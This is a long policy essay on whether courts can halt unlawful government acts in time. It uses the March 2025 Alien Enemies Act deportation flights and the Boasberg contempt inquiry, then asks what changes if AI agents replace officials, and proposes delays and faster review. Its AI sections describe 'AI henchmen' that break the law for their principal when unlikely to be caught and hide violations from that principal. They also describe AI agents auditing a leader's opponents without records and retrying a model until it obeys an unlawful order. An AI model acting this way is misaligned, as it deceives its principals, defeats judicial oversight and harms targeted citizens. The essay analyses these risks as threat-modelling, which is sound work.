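On Friday, March 14, 2025, President Trump signed a proclamation under the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law from 1798, to deport Venezuelans whom the government accused of belonging to a gang. The White House did not publish it until Saturday afternoon, but civil liberties lawyers had anticipated it and sued early that day. James Boasberg, the chief judge of the federal trial court in Washington, blocked the deportation of the five named plaintiffs that morning and called a 5 p.m. hearing to consider everyone else the proclamation covered.

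Boasberg asked the government's lawyer whether any flights were about to leave. The lawyer did not know, so Boasberg paused the hearing to let him find out. Two planes took off from Texas during the break. At about 6:45 p.m. Boasberg extended the order to the whole group and said that any plane already in the air must turn around. His written order, issued about 40 minutes later, forbade the government to remove the men but did not mention the planes.

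The planes flew to Honduras and then to El Salvador, where they landed around midnight Washington time. The government handed more than a hundred men covered by the order to a prison called CECOT. They spent four months there, and their lawyers say guards regularly beat them. A third plane left Texas after the written order, but the government said everyone on it was deportable under other laws.

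The judge's spoken order came too late to stop the planes from leaving, but about five hours before the men were handed over to El Salvador, which was the step that was hard to undo. The crews could have turned back, or the officials on board could have kept the men in American custody after landing. The court was therefore fast enough to meet the timing condition, even though the government had kept its proclamation unpublished for most of a day. The flights are mainly a case of the enforcement gap, assuming the order meant what the judge says it meant.

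The government denies that it disobeyed. It argued that only the written order counted, and that it had already "removed" the men when the planes left American territory. Reuveni, the dismissed Justice Department lawyer, alleged in a June 2025 complaint that Emil Bove, then a senior department official, told colleagues the day before the flights that the planes must leave whatever happened, and that they might have to ignore the courts. Bove told senators that he had never advised anyone to violate a court order.

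In April 2025 the Supreme Court cancelled Boasberg's order by five votes to four, ruling that the men should have sued in the district where the government was holding them. Nine days later Boasberg found probable cause that officials had committed criminal contempt by disobeying the order before it was cancelled. The government could avoid a prosecution by trying to regain custody of the men. If it refused, Boasberg would identify the officials responsible. He would appoint a private prosecutor if the Justice Department declined to prosecute them, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

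None of that had happened eighteen months later. An appeals panel threw out the finding in August 2025. In November the full appeals court let Boasberg resume, and the government named Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, as the official who had decided to proceed with the transfer. Boasberg planned to hear witnesses in December, but the panel halted the hearing. In April 2026 the panel ordered him, by two votes to one, to end the inquiry.

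Lederman (2026), a law professor and former Justice Department official, argued in *Chief Judge Boasberg’s Contempt of Court Inquiry Involving Blanche and Bove* that the panel had effectively condoned a plan by senior officials to disable judicial review. In June the full court agreed to hear the case (ABC News, *Full appeals court to hear arguments over contempt inquiry into CECOT deportations*, 2026).

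The D.C. Circuit heard three hours of argument on September 29, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* (2026). Brett Shumate, for the Justice Department, said that investigating crimes is a prosecutor's job, not a judge's. He wanted Boasberg to refer Noem for contempt and pursue no one else, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Weighs Limits on Boasberg's Contempt Inquiry*. Noem's former colleagues would then have decided, at least at first, whether to prosecute her. Judge Cornelia Pillard asked whether courts were at the mercy of the executive. Most of the judges seemed inclined to let the inquiry continue, as News From The States' *Appeals court poised to allow contempt probe of DHS deportation flights* (2026) reported, but they did not say when they would rule.

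If Boasberg wins, he will only have permission to find out who was responsible. A trial would come later, and the president could pardon anyone convicted.

### "Complying, appealing and winning"

The White House says that higher courts have overturned unlawful rulings and that it will keep complying with lawful ones. The Justice Department has been blunter about detention cases, saying in a statement quoted in Reader Supported News' *How ICE Defies Judges’ Orders to Release Detainees, Step by Step* that there would be no concern over following orders if "rogue judges" followed the law. Will Chamberlain, a lawyer at a conservative advocacy group, told Thanawala that officials were "generally complying, appealing and winning", and that they would be losing if they were routinely defying orders.

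This is partly right. The Associated Press found that in seven of every eight lawsuits in which courts had blocked the administration, no court had ruled that it disobeyed. In almost half of the rest, higher courts sided at least partly with the government. In March 2026, for example, an appeals court found that a judge had probably gone too far by ordering bail hearings for detained immigrants throughout the country. District judges can be wrong, and a government that believes they are is entitled to say so and appeal.

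But winning an appeal does not excuse disobeying the order in the meantime. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the Supreme Court upheld contempt convictions against Martin Luther King and other ministers for marching in defiance of an injunction that was quite possibly unconstitutional, because they had not challenged it in court first. The same rule applies to the government, which is why Boasberg could pursue contempt of an order that the Supreme Court had cancelled. The White House's promise to obey "lawful" rulings is therefore weaker than it sounds, since it seems to let officials decide which rulings are lawful.

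When higher courts side with a government that has disobeyed a lower court, they may encourage it to disobey again. Justice Sonia Sotomayor made this complaint in a June 2025 dissent that two colleagues joined. The effect is hard to test, because the administration might have behaved the same way without the higher courts' help.

A more sympathetic explanation for the detention cases is that the government was overwhelmed. Filings rose from January 2025 to a peak in February 2026, when thousands of petitions arrived each week, and the offices answering them were often short of lawyers. This could easily explain a report that came a day late. It is less convincing as an explanation for why officers moved a prisoner to another state a few hours after a judge had forbidden it. Pompilio and Wittes write that the government's excuses are believable one at a time but hard to believe when the same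 violations appear in courts across the country. The government also chose how many people to arrest. A government that acts on a large enough scale can disobey hundreds of orders without anybody deciding to defy a judge. This would be even easier if it could automate the paperwork for arrests but not its answers to the courts.

### What the counts leave open

The counts are good evidence that disobedience is no longer exceptional. Scholars and former judges told Thanawala that they could recall at most a few violations per four-year term under other recent presidents. But this compares a systematic search with people's memories. Parrillo found that earlier administrations were often slow to obey orders that required them to do something, such as issue a regulation by a deadline, and nobody used software to search every court record and count those failures. The increase is surely real, given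 how much judges appointed by presidents of both parties have written about it, but nobody can reliably say how large it is.

All the counts also miss violations that judges never find out about, including serious ones that nobody outside the agency can see. Some of the violations on the New Jersey list are not in the records of the cases concerned, and the judges would probably never have known of them if the government had not admitted them in another case.

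These cases are also a risky basis for predicting how a government would respond to an order that stood between its leader and lasting power. A government loses very little by releasing one detainee, so it is not surprising that officials gave way after a threat or two. They backed down less readily in the policy lawsuits, where more was at stake. But the public would understand an order against cancelling an election far more easily than one about grant conditions, which suggests, under both Vanberg's model and Weingast's, that openly defying it would be more dangerous for the leader. Defying it would also require more people to take part. The deportation flights continued after a judge had told the government to stop because enough pilots, guards and officials were willing to carry on that evening.

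## What changes when AI systems carry out the orders

A leader who ignores a court still needs people to carry out orders. The deportation flights of March 2025 needed pilots, guards and officials, and cancelling an election would need far more people. Any of them can refuse, work slowly, talk to a journalist or testify later. A leader might instead be able to give the same work to AI agents that would do none of these things.

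A ruling stops an unlawful act only if the people carrying it out stop. AI agents can do a growing share of the government's office work, and whoever controls their training or instructions may be able to make them put one person's wishes above the law. If the agents do enough of the work, people can no longer stop the act by refusing to take part. The weakest step in this argument is probably the assumption that agents can do enough of the work, because many of the things a government does to people still require other people.

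### How AI could become loyal to one leader

Forethought does not expect AI to be loyal only to one leader by default, because its use in government and the army will attract scrutiny and pressure to make it follow the law. But Forethought describes scenarios in which this could still happen. In one, an army facing a rival power hurriedly buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. In another, a popular president demands AI systems that put presidential directives first and make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, but the courts allow the plan.

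A leader can want obedient AI systems without planning a power grab, because obedient staff are useful to any leader. A leader might still hesitate to adopt them, knowing that a successor would inherit the same systems. Forethought points out that most early US presidents followed George Washington's example and did not seek a third term. These points offer little reassurance about a leader who does not intend to have a successor.

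*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to their principal, the person they work for, and break the law when it helps the principal and they are likely to get away with it. Such an agent would obey a court order if disobedience would probably get its principal fined, and disobey if nobody was likely to find out. It might also hide the violation from its principal, who could then truthfully deny knowing about it.

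*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of AI tax agents that pick the president's opponents for audits without leaving a record of any decision to do so. President Richard Nixon's White House wanted similar audits and had a list of enemies. The heads of the Treasury and the tax service declined to use the list, although Nixon could have dismissed both, as Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026) recounts.

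Rozenshtein focuses more on how AI could control officials than on how it could replace them. Career civil servants can stall, misread an instruction or not know what the president wants, and no president can supervise nearly three million employees. Rozenshtein imagines "TrumpGPT", a model trained on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. It would check every memo against the president's priorities and supply presidential opinions on questions the president had never considered. Officials could still refuse an instruction, but their superiors would find out much sooner.

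The Administration for Children and Families, part of the US health department, already has two AI tools that look for grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Eric Ueland, a senior official at the White House budget office, has suggested using AI to keep agencies' work consistent with "presidential intent". Such tools are not improper in themselves, because presidents are entitled to have their lawful policies followed. They would become dangerous if they also flagged officials who were obeying a judge.

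### Two hundred people or five

An order is more likely to be carried out when it depends on fewer people. Suppose each person has a 2 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others, and one refusal is enough to stop the order. An order that needs 200 people would then go through about 2 percent of the time (0.98^200). If obedient software replaced 195 of them, it would go through about 90 percent of the time (0.98^5).

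Officials in the same agency do not decide independently, because they hear the same news, get the same legal advice and watch their colleagues. Suppose instead that nine orders in ten look routine, and each person has a 0.1 percent chance of refusing any one of them. The tenth looks plainly unlawful, and each person has a 19.1 percent chance of refusing it. The average refusal rate is still 2 percent, but the results are very different.

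| People needed | Independent refusals (2%) | Order looks routine (0.1%) | Order looks plainly unlawful (19.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2% goes through | 82% goes through | Almost never goes through |
| 5 | 90% goes through | 99.5% goes through | 35% goes through |

Across both kinds of order, a staff of 200 now lets through about 74 percent, compared with 93 percent for a staff of five. Automation makes little difference to orders that look routine, because nearly everyone would have obeyed them anyway. It matters most for obviously illegal orders, which a large staff would almost certainly have blocked.

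The calculation also assumes that a leader cannot replace whoever refuses. In October 1973 Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned, but the next official in line carried out the order. The refusals still caused a public outcry that badly damaged Nixon. A refusal can be valuable even when it fails to stop the order, because it delays the leader and warns everyone else.

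If AI systems replace 200 workers, whether to obey an order may become one decision instead of 200. Forethought notes that an entire AI workforce could consist of copies of one system. Copies with the same training and instructions will nearly all obey or nearly all refuse, so if the chance of refusal is 2 percent, the order has about a 98 percent chance of being carried out, however many copies it needs. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) makes a similar point about agents that different organisations use. Most will probably run on a handful of underlying models, so their actions could be closely correlated even if they look like separate systems.

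Copies of a model can give different answers, depending on chance and how the request is worded. This can help the leader, who can ask again after a refusal. If a model refuses an order 98 percent of the time, fifty independent attempts have about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one agreement. A human clerk who received the same illegal request fifty times would remember the earlier ones and might well tell somebody.

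The tendency of AI workers to behave alike can also work against the leader. If they all run on a model that reliably refuses unlawful orders, the leader loses the whole workforce at once. Advocates of designing AI to follow the law hope for this outcome.

### Which reasons to obey survive

People obey courts partly because they fear punishment, but that fear is gone when software takes over their work, because a judge cannot jail an AI agent. Kolt considers penalizing the agents themselves, such as by disabling them or confiscating their assets, but sees several problems. Developers may not want to build agents that respond to such penalties, very capable agents may be hard to disable, and the threat may not deter a system whose motives are unlike a person's.

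Judges rarely manage to punish anyone for contempt, but subordinates who carry out unlawful orders can also be prosecuted under ordinary criminal law. The law professor Jack Goldsmith, whom O'Keefe and colleagues quote, calls the threat of prosecution "a very powerful check" on the executive branch. Because former presidents have broad immunity, the people who carry out an unlawful order may be the only ones prosecutors can charge. If software carries it out instead, prosecutors may have very few people left to charge.

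Having fewer people carry out orders could make it easier to identify who was responsible. Most of the Minnesota detention cases closed without anyone naming the officials who had disobeyed. If three people had run the whole system, the judges would have known whom to question.

Professional norms could survive automation, because developers can train a model to respect the law, and leading companies already instruct their models to do so. But a leader cannot easily erase the norms that officials learned in law school, in earlier jobs and from colleagues, whereas a leader who controls an AI system can change its instructions or replace the model. The leader may also be able to mislead the system. Forethought expects AI systems to know less about their situation than people do and to be easier to fool. An official who hears that a higher court has overturned an order can check the news, but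 an AI agent without internet access has only the information its operator provides.

Public anger restrains a government only if people find out what it is doing. In the earlier example of Vanberg's model, the government complied with a ruling only if voters had more than a 25 percent chance of noticing evasion. If automation leaves fewer insiders to leak and that chance falls from 30 to 20 percent, the government does better by evading the ruling, even though voters care as much as before.

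How much angry citizens can hurt a state depends on how much it needs them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments respond to their populations largely because they need taxes, workers and soldiers. States that live on oil revenue need less from their citizens, and their rulers can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to have a similar effect if it produces most of a country's wealth and staffs its security forces. The effect is not inevitable, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

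Automating government offices would not by itself make citizens dispensable in this way. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour has received around 60 percent of US national income for more than a century. As long as that remains roughly true, a general strike or widespread refusal to pay taxes would hurt the government badly. Voters can also remove a government regardless of where its money comes from, if someone counts the votes honestly. Surveillance is a more immediate danger, because AI that helps police predict and break up protests could weaken public pressure well before the economy stops needing workers.

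A court ruling also helps people act together, because each official knows that the others have heard it. Whether an AI system refuses an order does not depend on whether others have refused or are expected to, unless somebody designs it that way. The ruling would still help voters, legislators and the remaining officials coordinate, but it would not affect the AI workforce carrying out the order. Coup plotters with a loyal AI workforce would also have less need for a signal of their own, such as a radio announcement, and courts and parliaments would have fewer hesitant soldiers to win over.

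### Whom a court can still order

Under Rule 65(d)(2), a federal injunction binds the parties, their agents, and anyone who knowingly acts with them. "Agents" here means people and organisations that act for a party, not AI agents, which have no legal duties of their own under current law. A court issuing an order about an AI system therefore has to tell a person or company what to do.

US courts are very reluctant to issue orders to the president personally. In *Mississippi v. Johnson* (1867), the Supreme Court refused to bar President Andrew Johnson from enforcing laws governing the defeated South. Plaintiffs usually sue the officials below the president instead, which works well when those officials have to carry out the policy. If software did all of an agency's work, plaintiffs could still sue its head, but the order might bind a few dozen people instead of thousands. A judge can give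 orders directly to a company leader, who does not have a president's protection.

The most useful people to name in a court order may be the technicians who run the AI system. They can revoke an agent's access to a payments database or shut the agent down, and they face the same penalties as any other employee who disobeys. The judge would do well to order them to take one of those steps. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that if an injunction only tells a principal to keep an AI henchman within the law, the agent would still look for ways to help the principal without risking a contempt finding. Civil contempt does not require intent, so a principal who knew nothing of the violation could still be held in contempt, but only if the court found out about it.

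A judge cannot jail software, but can order the company that supplies it to stop and fine the company if it refuses. If the supplier is not a party to the lawsuit, the order binds it only if it is helping a party, and courts have drawn this line differently for internet companies. In *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), an appeals court held that a website did not have to take down defamatory posts because it had done nothing since the injunction to help the people who wrote them. But in *Arista Records v. Tkach* (2015), a federal judge in New York ruled that the internet company CloudFlare was bound by an order against a music piracy site because it kept providing services to the site after learning of the order.

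An AI company that runs a model on its own computers for an agency looks more like CloudFlare, because each answer is a new service and the company can cut off the agency's account. A company that has only sold the agency a copy of the model is closer to the website in *Blockowicz*.

A data-centre operator may not know what its customer's software is doing, but it can disconnect the machines. If the operator is not helping the customer closely enough for Rule 65 to apply, a court might still be able to order it to help enforce a ruling under the All Writs Act. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order under that Act requiring a phone company to help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. It reasoned that courts can sometimes give orders to outsiders who are in a position to frustrate a ruling, even if they have done nothing wrong. Such orders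 have mostly helped the government, and it is less certain that judges would use them against the government's own computing.

US agencies currently depend heavily on outside suppliers for AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that contractors had helped develop 72 percent of the AI uses in full operation for which agencies gave details. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported an estimate that removing Anthropic's models from Pentagon systems would take at least three months. So if a court ordered a supplier to stop, the agency could not immediately switch to another company.

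But some suppliers have no way to stop a model once the customer has it. In April 2026 Anthropic told an appeals court that it had no "kill switch" for its models after the Pentagon deployed them, and could not see what they were doing, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had a reason to stress this, because it was answering the Pentagon's claim that the company was a security risk. If Anthropic is right, an order to the company could block new versions and technical support but not the model already running on classified networks. Rozenshtein gives a clearer example. DOGE used a Meta model to sort employees' emails, and Meta could not prevent this because it had released the model for anyone to download.

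Suppliers also have reason to fear the government, which is a large customer and can punish them. In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed four AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes", as Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported. Anthropic would not accept mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The administration later told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's software, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). A supplier that accepted the Pentagon's wording could still obey an injunction, since a purpose that a judge has forbidden is not lawful. But other companies have seen that a supplier that refuses the government can lose federal business.

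Courts could not rely on AI suppliers for help if the suppliers were behind the power grab. Kolt warns that AI companies could direct the agents they build to enforce some laws and ignore others for their own benefit. If a judge ordered such a company to switch off an agency's system, the judge would be depending on the people the order was meant to restrain.

### How far US agencies have automated

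The official inventory of AI uses for 2025, which the White House budget office published in consolidated form in April 2026, is the best public evidence of how much of the government's work AI now does. It lists 3,611 uses, 69 percent more than a year earlier by Brookings' count. Some of this growth comes from better reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, and the agency told FedScoop that this was mainly because it had begun to include research projects.

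Nearly 60 percent of federal AI uses with a known status were still pilots or had not started, according to Brookings. Agencies classified 445 uses as "high-impact", meaning that AI output is the principal basis for a decision with serious consequences. The Department of Veterans Affairs has 215 of these, nearly half, including summaries of medical records. The Justice Department has 114 and Homeland Security has 55, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*.

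Law enforcement accounts for 170 of the Justice Department's AI uses and 86 of Homeland Security's. The FBI reported 50 AI uses in total, up from 19 a year earlier, including facial recognition and biometric matching, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. Such tools help to find or identify people, but officers still have to make the arrests.

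The inventory leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which matter most for a power grab, and other agencies can omit national security uses. Anthropic has said that defence and security agencies used Claude for tasks including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Brookings also notes that the inventory does not count DOGE's work, so it omits the best documented unlawful use of AI by the US government.

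Even for the uses it lists, the inventory shows little about how much people still decide. More than 85 percent of the high-impact uses in operation lack some of the required information about how the agency manages their risks. Agencies can also avoid the high-impact label by saying the AI is not the "principal basis" for a decision. An official who approves every recommendation without reading it could make a system look less important than it is. Between 2024 and 2025, 32 uses lost their earlier high-risk classification, including nine Justice Department law enforcement uses.

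Most of the uses listed in the inventory help employees read, search or write, so it does not show that US agencies have replaced the people who could refuse an unlawful order. A government still needs people to arrest and guard prisoners, fly deportation planes, search homes, argue in court and control crowds. O'Keefe and colleagues note that robots are advancing more slowly than software that does computer work.

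Coercion through records, such as revoking a visa or starting a tax audit, requires hardly anyone on site, and AI agents can already do much of this work. The humanities grants case comes closest to an example, though DOGE relied mainly on bypassing the agency's staff. A leader could probably use such methods to ruin opponents financially long before machines could arrest them.

Automated decisions can also put pressure on the people who remain. Officials and soldiers may find it harder to refuse an order if software can stop their salaries or suspend their security clearances the same day. If punishing disobedience became easy enough, a leader might not need to replace soldiers with robots.

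### Officials who obey unlawful orders

A sceptic could say this overrates human officials. Soldiers killed civilians at My Lai, and enough US officials cooperated for the deportation flights to continue after a judge told the government to stop them. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states run entirely by people have committed genocide. In a 1963 experiment by the psychologist Stanley Milgram, 26 of 40 volunteers followed instructions to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks, up to the machine's highest level. If most people obey, replacing them with obedient software might change very little.

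The objection is strong where officials already agree with the leader or regard the order as routine. Few of them would have refused, so using AI instead mainly saves labour. A leader can also fill the important posts with loyalists, which takes longer than using AI but achieves much the same result.

But human refusals can matter even if they are rare. In South Korea, most units followed their orders on the night of martial law, yet one colonel delayed the helicopters for at least 12 minutes. Rules can also restrain officials who often break them. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of prisons, which can seem lawless, but where prisoners report that legal rules make a real difference to their lives. An AI system that followed only the warden's wishes could remove even this limited protection.

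People are also more likely to refuse an order when they see others refuse. In a later version of Milgram's experiment, each volunteer worked alongside two actors who pretended to be volunteers and refused to continue partway through. Only four of 40 volunteers then went on to the highest shock level. If software had done the two actors' work, the volunteer would not have seen another person refuse.

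## Ways to delay action until review and to speed up review

Review comes in time if detection, filing, ruling and compliance are all complete before the unlawful act becomes irreversible. Reformers can therefore slow the act or speed up the review. For decades, legislatures have passed laws that delay government action, so the strengths and loopholes of these laws are fairly well known. AI tools for speeding up review are newer, and there is much less evidence about them.

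The table lists the main ways to slow the act.

| Measure | Effect on the timing condition | Existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | The act becomes irreversible later, and public notice speeds up detection | Limits on removing US voters before an election |
| Automatic stay | The first ruling takes almost no time | Protests against federal contracts |
| Expiring emergency power | The power ends without any filing or ruling | States of emergency in South Africa |
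| Legislative approval of AI systems | Review ends before the act begins | California's rules on police equipment |
| Sign-off by a second branch | Review ends before the act begins | Surveillance warrants |

### Waiting periods

A waiting period bars an official from taking an irreversible step until a set time after announcing it. In the earlier voter roll example, AI agents deleted 300,000 registrations in six hours, while the court took five days to review the deletions. If the agency had to publish its list and wait 30 days, the court could rule weeks before the first deletion.

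US law already has a similar rule. The National Voter Registration Act of 1993 bars states from systematically removing ineligible voters in the last 90 days before a federal election, though they may remove people one at a time. In August 2024, exactly 90 days before the presidential election, Virginia's governor ordered daily checks that led the state to remove about 1,600 people as suspected noncitizens. A federal judge ordered the state to restore them, but the Supreme Court suspended that order six days before the election without giving reasons. Virginia had argued that its removals were individual, not systematic. That argument would be easier to make with AI, because software can write a separate reason for every name on a list, as ChatGPT did for the humanities grants.

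The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a large merger to notify the government and usually wait 30 days before completing it, because a court cannot easily separate two firms once they have combined. A similar rule could require an AI company to give notice before changing who can retrain or instruct its strongest models.

Most waiting periods have exceptions for emergencies, because a government cannot wait 30 days to disconnect a hacked power station. But a leader can abuse these exceptions. US presidents must normally notify Congress up to 30 days before a large arms sale. In May 2019 the Trump administration declared an emergency over Iran and skipped the wait for $8.1 billion in sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. A narrower exception would let officials take only reversible steps at once. For example, they could suspend an account but would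 have to wait before deleting it.

A leader can also ignore the waiting period. President Trump did so when he fired the inspectors general, and the judge did not reinstate them. A stronger law could void any act taken without notice. That would protect an official's job, but it would not restore a deleted record.

### Stays that begin with the filing

An automatic stay halts an action as soon as somebody challenges it, before a judge reviews the challenge. The best-developed version is in federal contracting. Under the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, a losing bidder who protests promptly to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) stops work on the contract for up to 100 days while the GAO decides. The contracting agency can override the stay if it finds in writing that the work is urgent or in the country's best interests, but the bidder can challenge the override in court.

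*Life Science Logistics, LLC v. United States* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, 2026) describes one such dispute. A company that ran a warehouse for the national stockpile of emergency medicines lost the contract to a competitor and protested on November 20, 2023. The agency overrode the stay 17 days later. The company sued on December 13, and eight days later a judge ruled the override arbitrary. The GAO upheld the company's protest the following February, 99 days after receiving it.

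The company won quickly, in part because it did not have to prove irreparable harm or meet the other usual requirements for an injunction. The trial judge reasoned that Congress had already settled those questions by making the stay automatic, and the appeals court agreed that the usual test did not apply.

Contracting stays do delay lawful work. The GAO upheld only 14 percent of the protests it ruled on in fiscal year 2025, although agencies often correct a mistake before any ruling (GAO 2025). But without a stay, a flawed award can survive a successful protest. In one case from the same report, a bidder for Air Force satellite terminals filed too late to trigger a stay, so the winner kept working. The GAO found the award unreasonable, but the Air Force refused to reopen the competition because by then it would cost too much and take too long.

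Judges can also create automatic stays for their own courts. In May 2025 the chief judge of the federal court in Maryland ordered a short pause on deporting any immigrant who filed a petition there challenging their detention. Urgent petitions had been arriving at night and on weekends, and judges struggled to find out where the petitioners were. The current version, *Second Amended Standing Order 2025-01* (U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, 2025), requires petitioners to identify themselves and certify that they are detained in Maryland and need emergency relief. The clerk sends the order to the government's lawyers, and the government may not remove the person from the continental United States until 4 p.m. on the second business day. A judge can extend, shorten or cancel the pause.

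The Trump administration responded by suing all 15 of the court's judges, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States of America v. Russell*. The administration argued that the pause was an injunction granted without checking whether the person qualified for one. The judges replied that courts may give themselves time to decide whether they have power over a case. A judge from outside the district dismissed the lawsuit in August 2025, ruling that the executive could not sue the judiciary in this way. The government appealed, and the appeals court scheduled argument for October 30, 2026. The contracting stay is more legally secure because Congress wrote it into law.

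A leader can defeat an automatic stay by claiming urgency, and this exception is broad if a president's own order can help to supply the urgency. In March 2026 an agency that trains federal law enforcement officers overrode a stay two days after a bidder's protest, as PubKGroup's *COFC Rejects Protester's Attempt to Enjoin Agency's Override of CICA Stay* reports. The agency cited, among other reasons, a presidential order to hire more border agents. The court let the override stand. It also gave less weight to the bidder's likely harm because the bidder had waited 14 days to sue, during which a third of the remaining construction time had passed.

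In the humanities case, a stay triggered by the first lawsuit would have suspended the grant cancellations on day 30 instead of day 115. But the scholars sued too late to meet a deadline like the one for contractors, who may have only five days to file after the agency explains its decision. A stay against a mass action would also have to protect everyone in the same position. The Maryland order protects only people who file individually, so a similar rule on the day of the March 2025 deportation flights would have covered the five named plaintiffs and none of the other men.

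### Emergency powers that expire

An emergency power with a fixed end date expires without anyone having to win a vote or a lawsuit. Emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 end after a year unless renewed, as POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act* explains, but the president can renew them alone. The oldest emergency still in force dates from 1979, according to Protect Democracy's *The ARTICLE ONE Act*.

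A bill in Congress would give that choice to legislators. Under the ARTICLE ONE Act, which a Democrat and a Republican reintroduced in August 2026, a national emergency would end after 30 days unless both chambers approved it (Office of Rep. Steve Cohen, *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act*, 2026). Any member could force a vote, and senators could not block one by filibuster, according to Protect Democracy's *How the ARTICLE ONE Act fixes a glaring gap in emergency powers*. The bill keeps an existing rule that before using an emergency power, the president must name in a published document the law that grants it (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The rule helps outsiders see which powers a president is using, but only if the president complies. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, notes that presidents have ignored a separate duty to report emergency spending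 to Congress.

Automatic expiry also gives a leader less reason to obstruct the legislature. President Yoon sent soldiers to South Korea's parliament because martial law would continue unless its members voted to end it. If martial law had needed their approval to continue, keeping them out of the chamber would have caused it to lapse at the deadline.

Expiry after thirty days comes far too late to stop software that finishes in hours. It is more useful against powers that outlast a crisis, such as the surveillance in Rozenshtein's scenario, which continued after a 48-hour emergency. It does little to hinder the initial response to a real emergency because the president can act at once, though an attack might prevent Congress from meeting in time to approve an extension. A leader could also declare a new emergency on slightly different facts, so the law has to specify whether that restarts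 the thirty days.

Legislators may renew emergency powers too readily. In France the government can declare a state of emergency for only 12 days without parliament's approval, but after the terrorist attacks of November 2015 parliament extended one six times, and it lasted almost two years. South Africa makes repeated extensions harder by requiring a simple majority for the first and 60 percent for later ones. Without a vote, an emergency there lasts at most 21 days.

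### Approval in advance

A legislature could also require the government to get its approval before using a powerful AI system at all. The Institute for Law and AI's research agenda, first published by Lawfare, includes the questions of whether Congress should approve individual systems for particular functions and how its members could judge whether a system was safe.

Similarly, California's police forces have since 2022 needed local elected officials to approve their policies for using military equipment, including robots. That November, San Francisco's board of supervisors voted to let the police use robots to kill people in extreme circumstances, but reversed its decision a week later after a public outcry. The rule made the police disclose their plan and gave opponents time to object before the police used a robot this way.

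Approval can become outdated when a supplier retrains the model. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) suggests that an agency should have to give notice and explain the likely effects whenever an update substantially changes a system's decisions, its reasoning or whom it affects. The agency could look for such changes by comparing the system's results on the same test cases before and after the update.

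A leader could avoid the approval rule by using a system that nobody thought to list. DOGE used ordinary ChatGPT for the humanities grants, and a rule for high-capability government systems might well not have covered it. Officials can also ask others to run a tool they can't use themselves. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had asked outside agencies to run facial recognition searches that the city barred its own officers from running. In a real emergency, such as a fast cyberattack, months of legislative debate could leave a country without a defence it needs. Temporary approval for a narrow use would reduce that risk.

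Sign-off by a second branch applies to single actions instead of whole systems. A law could require a judge's consent before officials take a few especially dangerous steps, such as using military AI inside the country or cutting off a legislature's communications. Surveillance warrants already work this way. In national security cases, the US attorney general can approve urgent surveillance alone but must apply to a special court within seven days. This exception allows for emergencies, but seven days would be far too long for an act that is complete in an hour.

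That court's record is not very encouraging. It meets in secret and usually hears only the government. Between 1979 and 2012 it rejected just 11 of about 34,000 applications, although it required changes to others. It also approved the unlawful call-records programme that Edward Snowden revealed. After September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush bypassed the court by approving some wiretaps without its warrants, and the public did not find out for four years. Someone needs to argue the other side before the judge, and the people who operate the system need a reason to refuse any order the judge has not approved.

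### AI for judges, legislators and auditors

Faster review would reduce the need for some of these delays. Caputo's argument for it begins in 1887, when Congress created its first modern regulatory agency to deal with the railroads. Since then, agencies have needed more expertise to keep up with new technology, which has made their decisions harder for outsiders to understand. Judges and legislators have mostly checked whether agencies followed the right procedure, because they could not easily tell whether the agencies' conclusions were right.

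Caputo thinks AI could make agencies' decisions easier to examine. A congressional aide could ask which assumptions an agency's cost estimate depends on. Auditors could use AI to check every automated decision instead of a small sample. Each agency would keep a file on its AI systems, recording how it tested them, who could authorise changes and what had changed. Judges would trust an agency's technical work more if independent auditors had verified it. In a power grab, the most useful part of the file might be the list of people who could change a system and the dates of the changes.

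The plan depends on oversight becoming easier relative to the work it covers. Caputo expects this because checking an answer is usually easier than producing it, but accepts that the plan fails if the effort of auditing grows as fast as the systems' complexity. The expectation is reasonable for finding mistakes in benefit decisions, but less certain when the people who run a system are hiding what it does, because they could also falsify the file.

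The Lawfare agenda asks whether government AI could send congressional committees real-time updates, comply automatically with subpoenas or report abuses to Congress. It also asks whether another AI could audit secret systems without revealing sensitive information, and whether AI could help Congress negotiate and draft a law quickly. Real-time reporting would probably help most, since detection can easily be the longest step in review.

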